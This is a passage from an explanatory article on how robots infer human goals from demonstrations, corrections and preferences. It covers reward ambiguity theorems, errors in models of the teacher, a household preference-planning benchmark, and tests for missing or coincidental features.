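| The mug on the left | Chooses the action that best achieves the goal |
| The mug anywhere but on the left | Chooses the action that does most to defeat the goal |
| Nothing in particular | Puts the mug on the left regardless of the goal |

Another demonstration in a new layout could resolve the ambiguity between the laptop and the middle of the desk, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more demonstrations add nothing. They also show that, whatever policy a robot then follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

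Choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that reproduces the person's behaviour already contains nearly everything the third explanation needs, so that explanation is about as short as possible. A realistic account takes more code because it has to describe the person's goals and biases separately. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second explanation, adds almost nothing to the length. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and the researchers call this part of their result semi-formal.

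Reward learning is still possible despite the theorem, but an algorithm needs assumptions about people's goals or planning that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is the Boltzmann model, in which people tend towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can work well on many well-specified problems. People also often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. If a teacher puts a mug on a table, it is usually safe to assume that they meant to put it there. That assumption is less safe when the task is hard for the teacher, such as threading a needle with a robot arm.

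One way to test the assumption is to play a demonstration back and ask the teacher which parts they would do differently. The answer adds the teacher's judgement of the demonstration, which the recording doesn't contain. The theorem still applies, because the robot has to assume that the teacher answers honestly.

### What a wrong model of the teacher costs

Collecting more demonstrations tends to average out random errors but not systematic ones. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* gives the example of a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table. Suppose the teacher wants the mug 80 cm away but can only reach about 60 cm, and the placements vary with a standard deviation of 5 cm. After four demonstrations, an algorithm that models only random errors estimates the goal at about 60 cm, with a standard error of 2.5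 cm. After a hundred, the standard error falls to 0.5 cm, but the estimate is still about 20 cm short of the goal.

The paper suggests combining several kinds of signal, because this teacher could still compare two clips in which the robot reaches across the table. It leaves identifying the biased signals to future work. A user can collect a few comparisons after the demonstrations and check whether the learned reward predicts them. Systematic disagreement would suggest that at least one kind of signal is misleading.

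Many errors in the teacher model do little harm. If a slight bias changes the teacher's preference for one clip over another from 51% to 49%, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the two in the wrong order. But a 51% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.04, so the robot loses little by choosing the worse one.

The same small bias can do much more harm when the preference is strong. Suppose a teacher dislikes spills so much that the true reward for a clip without a spill is 6.9 higher than for one with a spill. Under the model, the teacher should prefer the clip without a spill 99.9% of the time. If the teacher presses the wrong button 2% of the time, the observed preference falls to 97.9%, and the inferred reward difference falls to 3.8. If finishing a minute earlier adds 5 to the reward, the robot should avoid the spill, but a robot that maximizes the learned reward would spill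 to save the minute.

A model of the teacher that includes the 2% error rate can correct this and recover the difference of 6.9 from enough answers, but the rate has to be about right. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. An observed preference of 97.9% is above that cap, so training would keep increasing the penalty for spills until something else stopped it. Even with the correct rate, the algorithm would need more than a thousand answers about spills to distinguish a 99.9% preference from a 99% one. With a few dozen answers, the size of the penalty depends almost entirely on the prior.

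A user can estimate the teacher's error rate by including some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a full cup against a spilled one. If the teacher gets 50 such pairs right, the error rate could still be as high as 6%, but is unlikely to be much higher. Showing some pairs again with the clips swapped would also reveal a habit of choosing the left-hand clip. Such tests seem worthwhile, since Hejna and Sadigh's teachers skipped questions and were sometimes inconsistent.

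Recent methods still rely on the Boltzmann model, even for behaviour that nobody intended as teaching. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot helps a person assemble a pizza and treats each of the person's actions as better than the alternatives available at that moment. The method assumes that the robot knows which features may matter and has to learn only their weights. It also assumes that people choose each action for its immediate reward. If distance is not among the features, someone who takes the mushrooms because they are closest could seem to like mushrooms. Adding these actions to the person's button presses improved the robot's estimates in simulation, and there was a similar trend with real users.

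### People correct a good robot differently

Most models of the teacher also assume that the teacher's standards don't depend on how well the robot is doing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times and could push the arm whenever it seemed to need help. Without help, the robot's planned movements would have succeeded 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% of the time for the rest.

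The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's movement revealed its target. Predictable movements were short and efficient, legible ones exaggerated the direction of the target, and illegible ones first headed towards other holes. The robot was following prepared paths, although participants thought it was learning from their corrections.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust a competent robot and therefore overlook its mistakes, but they found the opposite. The last two rows of the table combine the researchers' average rates with the planned success rates.

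| | Robot with 25% planned success | Robot with 75% planned success |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Implied share of failures among uncorrected attempts | 26% | 1% |
| Implied share of corrections that were unnecessary | 1% | 23% |

An algorithm would therefore often be wrong about the weaker robot if it treated silence as approval, and about the better one if it treated every correction as evidence of a mistake. The implied figures need some caution because Wang and colleagues separately report that failures made up 4.1% of uncorrected attempts with the weaker robot and 7.1% with the better one, which doesn't fit the other rates.

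People also corrected the better robot earlier, as long as its movements were legible or predictable. With legible movements, they stepped in when an average of 16% of the path remained, compared with 4% for the weaker robot. This timing matters for methods like the one from Xia and colleagues, which marks the ten actions before a takeover as bad. If people wait longer to correct a weak robot, its mistake may have happened well before those ten actions.

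Wang and colleagues suggest that people judge a competent robot more strictly than a weak one. Making the robot's movement legible had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted success or failure, but each combination of conditions had only ten participants, which may have been too few to detect an effect. When they analyzed timing, the researchers also treated repeated corrections by the same person as independent, which probably makes the timing results look more certain than they are.

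As a robot learns, it moves from one of these conditions towards the other. A user can check whether the teacher's standards have changed by showing the teacher the same recorded attempts early and late in training, and by having a second teacher who has not watched the robot learn judge them too. If the first teacher's answers change and the second teacher agrees with the earlier answers, the robot's progress may have changed the first teacher's standards.

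### Preferences that nobody states

A stated task can leave out some of what the teacher wants. A person who asks for an apple may want it washed first, as they always do, and put on the table by the door. *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Preference-based Planning benchmark to test whether a system can infer such habits from a few demonstrations.

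The benchmark has 290 preferences in 50 simulated scenes. Of the preferences, 75 concern details of an action, such as how full to pour a glass, 135 concern choices such as where to store food, and 80 concern the order of tasks. Each of the 5,000 test cases normally includes three demonstrations and a new, incomplete instruction in a different scene. The demonstrations may show several habits, so the system has to work out which one matters for the instruction.

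The team's later paper, *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026), tests newer models under three conditions. In the first, the model plans directly from the demonstrations. In the second, it writes down the preference it infers and then plans from that sentence. In the third, it receives the true preference. The score is the number of steps to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one, so failing to include washing an apple counts as one edit. The correct plans average 15.8 steps for choices and 35.9 for task order.

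| Model and input | Type of preference | Directly from demonstrations | After stating the inferred preference | With the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Choices | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Task order | 24.5 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5, written action logs | Choices | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5, written action logs | Task order | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
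| EILEV, video | Choices | 12.9 | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| EILEV, video | Task order | 33.1 | 33.0 | 26.6 |

The two stronger models planned almost perfectly when given the true preference, if it concerned a choice, so their difficulty was in inferring it. Across both types of preference, these models recovered about 72% of the performance they lost without the true preference when they wrote down the one they had inferred. This step barely helped EILEV, a smaller model designed for first-person video, which planned badly even when given the true preference.

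Only part of the benefit in this comparison comes from writing the preference down, because the prompt for planning directly never mentioned preferences. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to consider the person's preference but output only a plan, performance improved substantially. Writing the preference down gave a smaller additional gain. It also lets the teacher read a preference such as "wash fruit before cutting it" and correct it before the robot moves.

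The researchers also withheld the demonstrations to see how much the models could guess. Without them, GPT-5.5 named 82.0% of the choice preferences correctly, compared with 92.5% with them. For task order, its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 18.7%. Common sense therefore accounts for most of its success with choices, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the model learned from the person.

A demonstration that contradicts the robot's prior would better reveal whether the robot follows the teacher. If most people keep eggs in the fridge, the teacher can put them in the pantry in three different kitchens. If the robot still puts eggs in the fridge, it is relying on its prior.

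The benchmark makes inferring preferences easier than it would be in a real home. Planning programs and scripts produced the demonstrations, much as a program answered for the teacher in SkiP, whereas a person sometimes forgets a step, such as washing an apple. The researchers also selected demonstrations that showed the relevant preference, but a household robot would first have to find such moments in weeks of recordings.

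### When a relevant feature is missing

A robot can also misinterpret an accurate teacher if it has no way to represent what the teacher cares about. *Unified Learning* tested this with 500 simulated teachers and a robot arm. The teachers differed in how much they cared about the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each gave one demonstration and then ten comparisons.

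One learner assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. With all three features, it did better than a neural network that learned the reward from scratch. When the researchers removed any one of them, the feature-based learner got worse as the teacher answered more questions, and the network ended up ahead. The simulated teachers made only random errors, roughly as the learner assumed, so the missing feature was enough to make accurate feedback harmful.

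As a simplified example, suppose the teacher wants the arm to stay low but also to avoid a ball on the table, and the robot can represent height but not the ball. The demonstration stays low as it goes around the ball, which makes "low is good" nine times as probable as "high is good". The comparisons then happen to show a low path that nearly touches the ball and a high path that clears it, and the teacher prefers the high path each time. If the two paths differ by 1 in reward, each answer multiplies the odds of "high is good" by $e$, or about 2.7, under the Bradley-Terry model.

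| Comparisons answered | Odds of "low is good" to "high is good" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.2 |
| 10 | 1 to about 2,400 |

Every answer is correct, but the robot attributes the answers to the wrong feature. A larger prior data set wouldn't help if it didn't include the ball's position. Replacing the features with a neural network helps only if the network's input shows the ball.

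To look for a missing feature, a user can search for two clips whose known features all match, so that the learned reward scores them equally. Several people who know the task then choose the clip they prefer without consulting each other. If six people chose at random, they would all pick the same clip only about 3% of the time. Agreement suggests that they see something the robot doesn't represent, and the user can ask them what it is.

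### Features that match by coincidence

A network that takes images as input may have the opposite problem, because it represents many things that don't matter. Suppose a picture has 100 irrelevant features, such as whether the lamp is on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. The chance that a given feature is the same in all five success pictures is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 1 in 16. On average, about six will match by accident, and the robot can't tell from the pictures alone that they are irrelevant. With ten pictures, the expected number falls to 0.2.

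A teacher who deliberately changes every irrelevant feature between pictures, rather than leaving the variation to chance, can rule out all 100 with two pictures. In practice, teachers will overlook some features, especially those that never vary in their own kitchen.

The same thing happens with comparisons. If a feature differs between the clips in every pair but is unrelated to the teacher's choice, it still has a 1 in 512 chance of matching all ten answers. A network that can represent 10,000 such features would have about 20 that seem to explain the answers perfectly. More prior data helps if it contains cases where these features vary independently of success. Robometer's large training set didn't prevent it from rewarding movement of the wrong drawer.

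*Inferring the Unspoken* provides evidence of this from video. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 68.2% of the preferences about task order when the demonstrations and the test took place in the same room with the same objects, but 52.1% when the room was different. Xu and colleagues conclude that models that learn from video partly tie a preference to the room where it was demonstrated. GPT-5.5, which received written logs and had no view of the room, also fell, from 86.9% to 78.0%, so changes in the objects or the tasks probably caused some of Gemini's loss too. Gemini's score fell about seven points more than GPT-5.5's, which gives a rough estimate of how much the room's appearance matters.

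A user can test a learned reward in a similar way by keeping the result the same and changing one irrelevant thing at a time. If the score for a correctly placed mug falls when someone turns off a lamp or swaps the tablecloth, the reward depends on the lamp or the tablecloth. The user should also try the reverse, keeping the scene as it was in the success pictures and moving only the mug to a wrong spot. If the reward captures the goal, the score should fall a lot.

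### Tasks unlike the earlier ones

Prior tasks teach the system which coincidences to ignore, but they can also teach it to ignore something that a new task needs. In the small classifier with a fork and a robot arm, training on the prior tasks reduced the scale on the arm's position to zero, because the arm never affected success. If the new task is to move the arm out of the camera's view, the classifier still multiplies the arm's position by zero, so the gradient for the weight on that position is also zero. The inner step can't learn this task from any number of pictures. A real network would rarely suppress a feature so completely, but it might need many more examples than the five it normally gets.

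A user can estimate this risk before collecting any signals for a new task by dividing the prior tasks into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The test should use objects that don't appear in the training groups, since unfamiliar distractors were the most common cause of failure on FLO's real arm. If training from scratch does as well on the fifth group, the prior tasks have too little in common to help.

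Withheld prior tasks still come from the same collection, often with the same camera and table, so the user also needs some examples from the new setting. The most useful are near misses, such as a mug that overlaps the plate. Even if the classifier correctly rejects ten of these, it could still wrongly accept up to about 26% of similar failures. Ten examples are therefore too few to show that the classifier is safe to optimise against, though they can reveal a serious problem.

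### What the camera shows and what the robot can do

A goal classifier can't detect success if its input contains no sign of success. A photograph may look the same whether a screw is tight or loose, or whether a mug seen from the side is full or empty.

Two people can test in a few minutes whether the robot's camera images are enough to tell success from failure. One prepares real successes and convincing fakes, such as a loose screw turned to the right angle. The other tries to tell them apart using only the images. If that person can't do better than guessing, the robot probably needs another view or a different kind of sensor. If the images do show some difference, the fakes can be added to the classifier's training data as failures.

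Finally, the methods assume that the robot can carry out the task, or learn to, once it has the goal. The benchmark's third condition tests this by giving the system the correct answer to the inference problem and measuring the errors that remain. Even when GPT-5.5 was given the preferred order of tasks, its plans needed almost ten edits. On a real arm, a user can run a similar test by giving the planner the target's true coordinates, or by letting the policy practise with a success signal from a person. If the robot then succeeds only 60% of the time, the user should improve its movements before asking the teacher for more pictures or comparisons.

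If a robot fails to perform a movement after a demonstration prompt, the user can request the same movement in another way. If the robot succeeds with a written instruction, as Patel and colleagues' robot did with the sweater, it can perform the movement and probably misread the demonstration.
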